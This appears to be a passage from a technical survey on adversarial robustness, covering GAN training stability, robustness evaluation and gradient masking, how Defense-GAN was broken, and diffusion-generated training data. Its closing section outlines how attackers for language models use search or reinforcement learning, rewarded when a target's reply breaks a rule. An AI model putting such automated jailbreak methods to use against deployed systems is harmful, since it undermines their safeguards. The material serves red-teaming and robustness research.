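The two terms, called $R_1$ and $R_2$, penalise the discriminator's slope at real and generated images. When the generator already matches the data, the discriminator should be flat there, because any slope would push the generator away from the solution. For a discriminator with one weight, $D(x)=wx$, the slope is $w$, so each penalty adds $\frac{\gamma}{2}w^2$, which damps oscillation as the extra $x^2$ term does in the $xy$ game.

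Huang and colleagues prove that training converges if the networks start close enough to a solution and the learning rate is small enough. The proof does not cover whether training gets that close from random weights, so they rely on experiments for that part.

One experiment used StackedMNIST, whose images each contain three digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. A separate classifier counted how many of these combinations the generator produced. A KL divergence of zero would mean that the generator produced all 1,000 equally often.

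| Loss | Penalties | Kinds produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Standard GAN | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired comparison | $R_1$ only | Training diverged | – |
| Standard GAN | $R_1$ only | Training diverged | – |

The penalties kept training stable, and the paired loss stopped the generator from leaving out some kinds of image. Penalising only the real images ($R_1$ alone) wasn't enough, because the discriminator's gradient could still explode on generated ones. The theoretical guarantee for $R_1$ didn't prevent this, since it applies only near a solution.

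R3GAN also produced better images than many earlier GANs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better. On FFHQ, a set of face photographs, R3GAN scored 2.75 at 256 pixels, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 pixels, it scored 2.09 with one pass through the generator, slightly better than the 2.23 of EDM, a diffusion model that needed 79 passes. StyleGAN-XL scored 1.52, but its discriminator used a network already trained on ImageNet, which can lower FID without making images look better to people.

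Most of the improvement in image quality came from newer network designs. In a shorter comparison on faces, changing the loss reduced a stripped-down StyleGAN2's FID from 12.46 to 11.65, and modernising the networks then reduced it further to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that the more stable loss made the newer designs possible. They had not yet tested R3GAN on ImageNet at higher resolutions.

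Later work has scaled GANs to larger images. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 pixels after 60 epochs, while the best earlier one-pass result it lists is 3.43. The GAN generates a compressed representation, which a separate pretrained network turns into an image. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) also uses transformers and adds a penalty that keeps a generator's outputs consistent across resolutions. The paper still says that GANs have often scaled less well than diffusion and autoregressive models.

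R3GAN has also been used with small datasets. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) chose it to generate time-lapse images of embryos, citing its stability and variety.

### Stable images and stable attacks

Instability is a weaker objection to image-generating GANs than it was in 2019. The evidence doesn't show the same progress for an attack generator that trains against a changing classifier.

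An attack generator has no fixed set of correct outputs, because a perturbation that fools the classifier now may fail after the classifier's next update. An image generator has a fixed target, since the training images stay the same while the discriminator changes. Once the image generator matches them, the discriminator can be flat around every image. The classifier in joint training can never become flat everywhere, because it must still tell the classes apart.

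The two tasks also need different measures of success. FID and the number of modes produced measure how well a generator covers real images, not whether it has found the perturbation with the highest loss. An image generator could produce all 1,000 modes in StackedMNIST and still miss every input that fools a particular classifier.

R3GAN's loss could replace the realism loss in an attack such as AdvGAN. It doesn't directly apply to Wang and Yu's method, which has no separate discriminator. Stable training wouldn't remove the amortisation gap in either method.

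Training the image generator first and then keeping it fixed avoids much of the instability. Adversarial training can search the generator's latent space again for each classifier update, as Lin and colleagues did with StyleGAN. The search adapts to the current classifier without changing the generator's weights, though each update takes longer. Huang and colleagues left out of R3GAN some features that make it easier to find the latent code for a given image. This makes R3GAN less convenient for searches that start from a photograph, but searches that start from random codes don't need those features.

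## Testing whether the trained classifier is robust

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly under every change the budget allows. Nobody can try every change to an image, so a tester runs an attack and counts the images that survive. If attack $A$ finds the perturbation $\delta_A(x)$ for image $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta_A(x))=y\}\big]$$

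Here $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. The left side is the true robust accuracy and the right side is the accuracy measured under an attack, so any attack gives only an upper limit on the true value.

This limit is especially loose when the attack is the generator from training, because training has already fitted the classifier's weights to that generator's output. Wang and Yu's CIFAR-10 classifier did much worse against a newly trained generator of the same design. Hamm and Mehra's classifier withstood new generators but not FGSM.

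Testing with several attacks gives a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy than testing with one, provided that an image counts as correct only if it is classified correctly under every attack. Suppose two attacks each leave 60% of images correctly classified but succeed on entirely different images. Either attack alone gives a limit of 60%, but only 20% of the images are classified correctly under both.

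### A test procedure

The tests below start with the attack the classifier knows best and move away from it. The first six use the training budget.

| Test | What a sharp drop in accuracy would reveal |
|---|---|
| The generator from training | Training failed even against its own attack |
| A new generator, trained while the classifier stays fixed | The old generator lagged behind the classifier or got stuck |
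| PGD with many steps and random restarts | A separate search for each image finds perturbations that the shared generator misses |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks | The PGD test used an unsuitable step size or loss |
| A long gradient-free attack | The classifier's gradients mislead the attacks that follow them |
| An attack adapted to the defence | The defence works only against attackers who ignore how it works |
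| Inputs outside the training threat model | The robustness covers only the kind of change used in training |

A tester can stop once accuracy under attacks within the perturbation budget is unacceptably low, since further attacks cannot raise this upper limit on robust accuracy. If accuracy is still high, the tester has reason to try more attacks.

The number of steps is a poor guide to the strength of a PGD attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps against several robust classifiers and found that the loss usually levelled off after a few steps, whatever the step size. A tester should therefore also vary the step size and the starting point.

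### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a classifier makes mistakes within the perturbation budget but its gradients don't lead an attack to them. A classifier can learn to do this during adversarial training, because misleading gradients weaken the attack and so lower the training loss. A generator that takes the classifier's gradient as an input could be misled in the same way.

Masking can also come from the scale of the classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 2 and the only other class a score of 0. The correct class then has a probability of 0.881, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1 − 0.881 = 0.119. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the classifier's labels unchanged but shrinks this factor to about $10^{-87}$, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero, so it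 gives PGD no direction in which to change the input.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 classifier with this problem. An improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss left it with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its 81.30% on unaltered images. The four attacks in AutoAttack together reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. The classifier's developers had reported 43.17%, so they had evidently used a better test than a cross-entropy attack alone.

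Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack much more successful.
- Accuracy stays above zero even with an unlimited budget.

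Athalye and colleagues studied a defence that recoded each colour value as a string of ones and zeros. Its developers had measured 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but 67% under a black-box attack. A white-box attacker can also use any black-box attack, so the 80% figure had to be too high. Athalye and colleagues replaced the recoding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%.

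Jiang and colleagues checked for one of these signs by trying 100,000 random perturbations on each CIFAR-10 test image. The classifiers trained with their gradient and two-step attackers kept 82.67% and 83.10% accuracy, compared with 47.72% and 52.12% under 100-step PGD. Gradients therefore helped the attack, as they should. This rules out only severe masking, because random sampling is a weak attack in a space with thousands of dimensions.

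The budget check would be useful for the MNIST classifier that Jalal and colleagues trained on generated pairs, because its accuracy barely fell at a larger budget. If PGD still failed at a budget large enough to turn one digit into another, the attack would not be working properly.

### AutoAttack and its retests

AutoAttack removes most of the choices that let a tester run a weak attack by accident. Its settings are the same for every classifier, and an image counts as correct only if it survives all four attacks:

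- APGD on the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if too few recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, then resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD aims at nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
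- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

The scale-free loss divides one difference between scores by another. In its basic form it is

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the correct class's score and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and two others score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so the gradient no longer vanishes for that reason.

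Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers that always give the same answer for the same input. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the other classifier, the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

Two of the retested methods are relevant to learned attackers: adversarial interpolation training, which Jiang and colleagues combined with their gradient attacker, and Jang and colleagues' noise-driven generator. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks for comparison.

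| Classifier | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Square Attack | All of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, interpolation training | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues | 37.40 | 37.76 | 34.96 | 44.33 | 34.95 |
| MNIST, PGD training | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
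| MNIST, Jang and colleagues | 94.61 | 94.05 | 93.56 | 88.00 | 87.99 |

Interpolation training lost 32 points of accuracy and fell below PGD training. Cross-entropy APGD would not have exposed the problem, since accuracy under that attack was higher than the original paper reported. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy APGD did, which is one sign of gradient masking. Feature scattering, a related defence, fell from a reported 60.6% to 36.64%. Dong and colleagues had already found a similar accuracy, 37.5%, using a quite different attack that targets the classifier's features.

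The CIFAR-10 classifier of Jang and colleagues lost only 2.45 points in the retest, about as much as the PGD-trained network, so its reported robustness was low but largely genuine. On MNIST, their classifier's reported accuracy was five points above that of PGD training, but this advantage disappeared in the retest. Square Attack caused nearly all of the drop. It was also the strongest attack on the other MNIST networks, so testing only with gradient attacks on MNIST will probably overestimate robustness.

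These results cast doubt on the highest scores that Jiang and colleagues reported. When they added their gradient attacker to interpolation training, a CIFAR-10 classifier had 80.87% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 79.20% under 100-step PGD. Their own version of interpolation training without the attacker had 67.84% accuracy under 100-step PGD, close to the 68.7% that AutoAttack reduced to 36.45%. Adding the learned attacker changes how training finds perturbations but not the feature-based objective or the softened labels, so the resulting classifier may well have the same weakness.

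The retests don't include the combined classifier, so its accuracy under AutoAttack could be anywhere below the reported figures. Its reported score of 80.87% is about 21 points higher than the best CIFAR-10 accuracy in the retests at about the same budget, which was 59.53% for a classifier trained with additional data. Until someone tests the combined classifier with a stronger attack, it is safer to treat both its score and its gain over plain interpolation training as unconfirmed.

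Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known under any attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used the leaderboard, which then covered more than 120 classifiers, to test combinations of attacks chosen by an algorithm.

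Testing a defence that behaves randomly requires a modified attack, because the gradient from one run may not apply to the next. For such classifiers, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. They measured an accuracy of 26.3% for one classifier, compared with the 52.8% originally reported.

### How attackers broke Defense-GAN

An adapted attack is one that the attacker designs after learning exactly how the defence works. Defense-GAN shows how much this can matter. It doesn't train the classifier on adversarial examples. Instead, it tries to remove the perturbation before classification:

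1. Train a GAN on unaltered images.
2. For each new input $x$, search for the latent code $z^*$ that minimises $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$. The main experiments used 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starts.
3. Give the classifier the reconstruction $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$.

Samangouei and colleagues expected the generator to reproduce the digit but not the perturbation, because it was trained only on unaltered images. They also expected white-box attacks to be difficult, because the attacker would have to backpropagate through all 200 steps.

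The defence's first results looked excellent. On one MNIST classifier, it raised accuracy from 21.7% to 98.8% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, and from 14.1% to 98.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

In the same paper, black-box FGSM attacks with the same budget left the defended classifier with 93.1% or 91.4% accuracy, depending on the substitute model. These attackers knew less than the white-box attacker but lowered the classifier's accuracy more, so the white-box attack probably failed to find a useful gradient.

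Athalye and colleagues first tested whether the defence would work if its projection were perfect. They searched the latent space for an image $G(z)$ that was close to the original digit but misclassified. A perfect projection would leave such an image unchanged, because the generator can produce it. They found such an image for every digit, with an average $\ell_2$ change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier.

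These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN, but only because its search for a code is imperfect. It replaced each adversarial image with a slightly different one that the classifier classified correctly.

For a second attack, Athalye and colleagues ran the projection normally but treated it as having no effect when computing gradients. This is reasonable because the projection's output should look much like its input. The attacker then needs only the classifier's gradient at the reconstructed image and doesn't have to differentiate through the 200 steps. With changes limited to an $\ell_2$ norm of about 4.0 (0.0051 times the number of pixels), accuracy fell to 55%. The paper gives the attack's success rate as 45% in one place and 50% in another.

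Jalal and colleagues returned to the latent search and made its images robust to errors in the projection. Their attack solves

$$\max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[L\Big(f\big(G(z)+\sigma\tfrac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\big),\,y\Big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784}\le 0.0051$$

Here $\tau$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. The loss $L$ measures how far the highest-scoring wrong class is ahead of the correct one. Averaging over 100 noise samples favours images that stay misclassified when Defense-GAN reconstructs them with small errors.

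With the limit of 4.0 unchanged, the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST test images to 3%. That test used the settings of Athalye and colleagues, who had given Defense-GAN 20,000 steps for each reconstruction. With the original 200 steps, reconstructions varied more from run to run, so the attack tried several larger values of $\sigma$ and reduced accuracy to 5%.

Defense-GAN's measured accuracy thus fell from about 99% to 55% to 3%, although the defence itself did not change. The 3% figure applies to a budget nearly three times the average change needed to fool an undefended classifier. Defense-GAN may still offer some protection against smaller changes, which these attacks did not test.

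A classifier trained against a generator usually has no extra step like this at test time, but an attack can still target whatever the classifier's training rewarded, such as similar internal features in Baytaş and Deb's method.

### Checking the labels of unrestricted images

The last test exceeds the training budget or uses a different kind of attack, such as one based on another norm, rotations, fog or newly generated images. Each kind needs its own accuracy figure, because an average can hide a complete failure. For instance, the PGD-trained scene classifier of Poursaeed and colleagues resisted PGD but failed almost completely under spatial attacks.

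For newly generated images, the tester also has to establish the correct label. Song and colleagues used the majority vote of five raters. A sound check would follow these steps:

1. Generate the images and record the requested class and the classifier's answer.
2. Show each image to several people without revealing either label, and let them answer "not a valid image".
3. Mix in real images to measure how often the raters make mistakes.
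4. Compare the raters' label with the classifier's answer.

Suppose the generator was set to produce a 7, but the raters see a 1. If the classifier also outputs 1, it is right and the attack has failed. If it outputs 3, it has made a real mistake. Counting only images that match the requested class excludes this mistake, and so slightly undercounts the classifier's mistakes overall.

The attack success rate also depends on how many raters must agree. In a hypothetical set of 100 images, the classifier gives every image a label other than the requested class. All five raters confirm the requested class for 70 of the images, four raters for 12, three for seven, and two or fewer for the remaining 11. The attack success rate is 89% by majority vote, 82% if at least four raters must agree, and 70% if all five must.

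Requiring raters to agree unanimously can be less accurate than taking a majority vote. If each of five raters independently labels a clear image correctly 90% of the time, the majority is right 99% of the time, but all five are right only 59% of the time, so requiring unanimity would reject about 41% of clear images. For an ambiguous image that each rater has a 60% chance of labeling as requested, the majority confirms the label only 68% of the time, so another group of raters could easily decide differently. Reporting the full distribution of votes lets readers see how much of the success rate depends on such images.

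### Testing practice in cyber defence

GAN-based defences also protect computer networks, where they help detect intrusions and malware. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, and its current version covers 289 publications from January 2021 to June 2026. Most of these use GANs to detect threats or to generate extra training data for rare attacks, and only 21 are mainly about making a detector robust to adversarial inputs.

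According to the review, a claim of robustness needs a stated attacker, budget and level of knowledge, a measure of accuracy on unaltered data, and "preferably an adaptive or unseen attack". The review finds that studies evaluate adaptive attackers far less consistently than ordinary offline performance. Of the publications, 67.8% mainly address a general or unspecified threat, so a tester has no definite attacker to adapt to. None reports sustained testing in live operation.

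Other basic checks are rare too. Of the 231 publications with original experiments, 13.4% removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, 6.9% repeated their runs, and 7.4% released code or other materials. Independent retests are harder without released materials. Croce and Hein relied on published models and code for their retests, and had to leave out some defences whose developers supplied neither.

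Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues also looked for results they could compare across studies. They found 150 candidate pairs that shared a dataset and a measure, but none used equivalent data splits and preprocessing, so they did not calculate an overall effect of using a GAN. Their percentages may not represent the whole field, because they could not obtain the full text of 410 of the 718 reports they sought.

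## Alternatives to a GAN: diffusion models and trained attackers for language models

A generative model can contribute to adversarial training by making the attacks or by making extra ordinary images, which PGD then perturbs like any others. Making extra images has raised robust accuracy more, and diffusion models have generally supplied more useful images than GANs.

A diffusion model is trained on real images with noise added, and learns to estimate the clean versions. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many steps.

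### Extra images for PGD

Computing the attack with PGD avoids the amortisation gap. The two networks also cannot cycle, because the generative model finishes training before the classifier starts. The images are also more likely to show the right class, because the generative model is not trained to fool a classifier.

Extra images address robust overfitting, a weakness of adversarial training. After a certain point, the classifier keeps becoming more robust on its training images but becomes less robust on test images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 without extra images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.4% at its best point to 45.3% at the end of training.

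Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used a mixture of real and generated images:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,\hat y(x))\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of real images, and $\hat y(x)$ is the label that a non-robust classifier gives to a generated image. Both the generative model and the labelling classifier were trained only on the original CIFAR-10 training set, so the method needed no new data.

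This way of labelling images would not work for an attack generator. If the generator had learned to fool the labelling classifier, its images would enter training with the wrong labels. One of the theoretical conditions that Gowal and colleagues set is that no such images occur, and they note that ordinary random sampling is unlikely to produce them.

Generated images can improve robustness even when some of their labels are wrong. The classifier that usually labels them was 95.7% accurate on test images. When a classifier with only 74.5% accuracy labelled them instead, a Wide ResNet trained with them still reached 58.2% robust accuracy, compared with 54.4% without generated images.

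### GAN and diffusion images compared

Gowal and colleagues generated a million images from each of several models and tuned the proportion of real images for each. The table shows each model's FID and the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the same classifier architecture. It also shows the share of generated images whose nearest neighbour, among equal numbers of training, test and generated images, was another generated image. For an ideal generator, this share would be about one third.

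| Source of extra images | FID | Nearest neighbour also generated | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.4% |
| A Gaussian distribution for each class | 117.6 | 99.7% | 55.4% |
| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 26.4 | 75.9% | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.2 | 41.5% | 60.7% |

Even the extremely blurry Gaussian samples helped slightly, but only when real images made up 50% to 90% of each batch. StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM but gave a smaller gain. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 had memorised some of its training images and that DDPM covered the real distribution better. They caution that distances between image features are an unreliable measure of coverage.

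In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison on three datasets, using a leading GAN for each: StyleGAN for CIFAR-10, StyleFormer for CelebA and BigGAN for ImageNet at 64 pixels.

| Dataset | No extra images | GAN images | Diffusion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.1% | 52.5% | 60.6% |
| CelebA | 60.2% | 63.1% | 63.4% |
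| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 28.1% | 28.2% | 28.4% |

Diffusion images did best each time, but their advantage was large only on CIFAR-10. On CelebA, the GAN images helped nearly as much. The two papers also report opposite effects for StyleGAN images on CIFAR-10, which raised accuracy by almost four points in one and lowered it slightly in the other. The mixing proportion may explain part of the difference, since Gowal and colleagues found that the best proportion depends on the generative model.

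Sehwag and colleagues also trained classifiers with randomized smoothing, a method that can certify that no perturbation within a given $\ell_2$ distance changes a prediction. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training data raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 66.2%. Adding 500,000 real images from the web instead gave 63.8%.

### Measuring which images will help

Training on generated images helps only if robustness on them carries over to real ones. Sehwag and colleagues proved a limit on how much it can change. They define a classifier's robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. When the classes are equally common in both sets,

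$$\big|\text{Rob}(h,\tilde{\mathcal{D}})-\text{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D})\big| \le W(\mathcal{D},\tilde{\mathcal{D}})$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ the real distribution and $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ the generated one. $W$ is the optimal transport distance between real and generated images of the same class, averaged over the classes.

Suppose every generated image of a class lies at 1 on a line, every real one lies at 2, and the classifier makes mistakes from 5 onwards. The robustness is 4 on the generated images and 3 on the real ones. The difference of 1 equals the distance between the two sets.

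$W$ is hard to estimate from samples, so they used discriminators instead. Ordinary discriminators didn't help, because even a four-layer network separated real images from those of every generative model almost perfectly. They therefore trained discriminators on perturbed images and measured how quickly accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, as the perturbation budget grew. Their measure, ARC, is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 100%, it would reach 50% at a budget of 0.24 for an ARC of 0.06, and at a budget of 1.28 for an ARC of 0.32.

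They then trained a ResNet-18 only on generated images and tested it on real ones. Training on the 50,000 real images instead gave 48.7% robust accuracy.

| Generative model | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.2 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.9 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 13.0 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.3 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.3 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.6 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
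| DiffBigGAN | 4.6 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranked all seven models correctly, while FID did not. WGAN-ALP had nearly three times the FID of DiffBigGAN but produced a classifier that was 11 points more robust. FID is therefore an unreliable guide for choosing a generative model for this purpose, though a ranking of seven models on one dataset is limited evidence for ARC. ARC can also be used to pick the most realistic individual images, but this improved robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks by only about half a point on average.

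### Better diffusion models and more images

Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with EDM, a later diffusion model, and kept nearly the same training method. A Wide ResNet trained with a million EDM images reached about 63.4% robust accuracy, matching the result that Gowal and colleagues had obtained with 100 million DDPM images. A larger network trained with 50 million EDM images reached 70.7%, compared with the previous best of 66.1%.

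EDM takes the class as an input, so its images come with labels. With 20 sampling steps, it gave 63.4% robust accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a version without the class input. Most of the gain over DDPM therefore did not depend on that input.

The number of sampling steps had little effect on robust accuracy once the images were reasonably good. Five steps gave an FID of 35.5 and 57.8% robust accuracy. Ten steps gave 2.5 and 62.8%, 20 gave 1.8 and 63.4%, and 40 gave 1.9 and 63.0%.

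The next table shows the effect of the number of images when the training time stays the same.

| Generated images | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Half a million images were enough to remove robust overfitting. Increasing the number to 50 million added less than two points, because a network of this size could not make full use of them in 400 epochs. With 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, the same architecture reached 67.3%.

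Diffusion models can also help without supplying images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) aligns the classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model during adversarial training and reports consistent improvements across datasets.

The benefit is much smaller where real images are plentiful. Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.9 points on full-size ImageNet, from 44.4% to 45.3%.

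### How far more data can go

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* asks how much further this approach can go on CIFAR-10. It models the loss as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the classifier and $D$ the number of training images. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results of many training runs, and $B$ and $E$ also depend on the FID of the generated images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. One version of the model puts $E$ at 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76, and at 0.48 for perfect images.

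The fitted formula showed that the earlier record holder was too large for its amount of data. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same computation on more images, was about one percentage point more robust. A larger run reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% on unaltered images. Another classifier reached 71.7% after training on generated images alone.

According to the same formula, robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Extrapolating over so many orders of magnitude is uncertain, but the estimate is a good reason to look for better training methods as well as more computation.

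Part of the remaining error comes from invalid test images. The researchers had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best classifier. They judged 727 of them invalid because the image no longer clearly showed its original class. When the attacked classifier is robust, even a perturbation within the 8/255 budget can change an image enough that its original label no longer fits.

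Without the invalid images, the classifier's accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The corrected figure is probably a little too high, because nobody rated the 7,371 images that the classifier got right, and removing any invalid ones among them would lower it.

### Current records

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is a Wide ResNet with an addition called MeanSparse. It has 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* takes its robust classifiers from RobustBench, and the newest date from 2024.

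The 75.3% may be too high. MeanSparse, an operation added to a classifier after adversarial training, appeared to improve accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100, but the gain disappeared under an attack adapted to the defence. RobustBench lists a MeanSparse classifier at 44.8% under AutoAttack and 42.3% under the adapted attack. The classifier it was built from, which Wang and colleagues had trained with EDM images, has a lowest known accuracy of 42.7%. If the same happened on CIFAR-10, the best figure would be close to the 73.7% from the scaling study, whose classifier has the same basic architecture.

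On ImageNet, robust accuracy is lower even though the budget is only 4/255. The 30 classifiers that Bunzel examined average 46.7% under AutoAttack and 73.1% on unaltered images.

Making a classifier robust still reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. The 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers tested at the usual budget score on average 7.6 points lower on these images than ordinary networks with the same or a related architecture. For ImageNet, the difference is 8.5 points. Papers on robust training rarely report this comparison, so readers can easily underestimate the loss of accuracy.

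### Attacks made with diffusion models

A diffusion model can also generate unrestricted adversarial examples. The attacker can guide the sampling by shifting the partly denoised image after each step in a direction that makes the target classifier more likely to err. Later denoising steps tend to remove changes that look unnatural. The attacker can also search for starting noise that leads to a misclassified image, much as an attacker using a GAN searches for a latent code.

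Neither method guarantees that the image still shows the requested class, so human raters are as necessary here as they are for GAN images.

The main practical difference is that diffusion models need more computation. A GAN makes an image in one pass through its generator. Wang and colleagues used 20 sampling steps for their diffusion model, which take at least 20 passes, and some samplers use two passes per step. Guided sampling adds a forward and a backward pass through the classifier at each step.

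Searching for the starting noise takes even more computation. A search of 100 gradient steps needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the generator for a GAN, but 2,000 of each for a diffusion model with 20 denoising steps. *Latent Transfer Attack* avoids this because its search leaves out the denoising steps.

Adversarial training would repeat this computation at every update, because the attack must adapt as the classifier changes, but extra training images can be made once and reused. Generating 50 million images at 20 steps each takes a billion passes. Wang and colleagues then trained their largest classifier for 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images, or 100 million images in total. The scaling study estimates that training with ten PGD steps takes about 27 forward passes per image, which gives a total of 2.7 billion passes.

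If a pass through each network took the same computation, a GAN would reduce the total by about a quarter, from 3.7 billion to 2.75 billion. That saving would be worthwhile only if the GAN's images were equally useful. The GANs in these comparisons predate R3GAN, which matched EDM's image quality on small ImageNet images with a single pass. Because FID predicts robustness poorly, R3GAN's images would need to be tested in adversarial training.

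A diffusion model can also clean each input before classification, as Defense-GAN tried to do with a GAN. Wang and colleagues point out that this makes each prediction take at least ten times as much computation, and that such defences may be vulnerable to attacks on their intermediate steps. Training a classifier on diffusion images adds no computation when it makes predictions.

### Why text needs a different kind of attacker

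The methods for images rely on small changes to pixel values. A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can replace one token with another, such as "good" with "bad", but can't change a token by a small fraction.

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector called an embedding, and the loss does have a gradient with respect to that vector. But a changed vector is hard to turn back into text. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1, 0), "fine" has (0.7, 0.5), and the gradient points in the direction (0, 1). A step of 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1), which is not the embedding of any token. The nearest embedding is still that of "good", so rounding to the nearest token undoes the attack.

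A generator that writes text computes a probability for each possible next token and then picks one. A tiny change in its weights changes the probabilities slightly but usually leaves the chosen token the same, so the target model's loss gives the generator no useful gradient. The generator in an image GAN doesn't have this problem, because its output changes smoothly with its weights.

Attackers for text therefore use search or reinforcement learning. A search proposes changes to a prompt, runs the target model on each version and keeps those that work best. The gradient with respect to the embeddings can suggest which changes to try, but the attacker has to run the model to see whether they work. Like PGD, a search starts again for each prompt.

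Reinforcement learning instead trains an attacker that can write many prompts. After the target replies, a judge gives the prompt a reward $r(s)$, for example 1 if the reply breaks a rule and 0 if it does not. The attacker's weights $\phi$ then change according to

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_\phi}[r(s)] = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_\phi}\big[r(s)\,\nabla_\phi\log p_\phi(s)\big]$$

The right-hand side depends only on the reward and the attacker's probabilities, so no gradient has to pass through the text or the target. The method also works on a target that returns only its replies.

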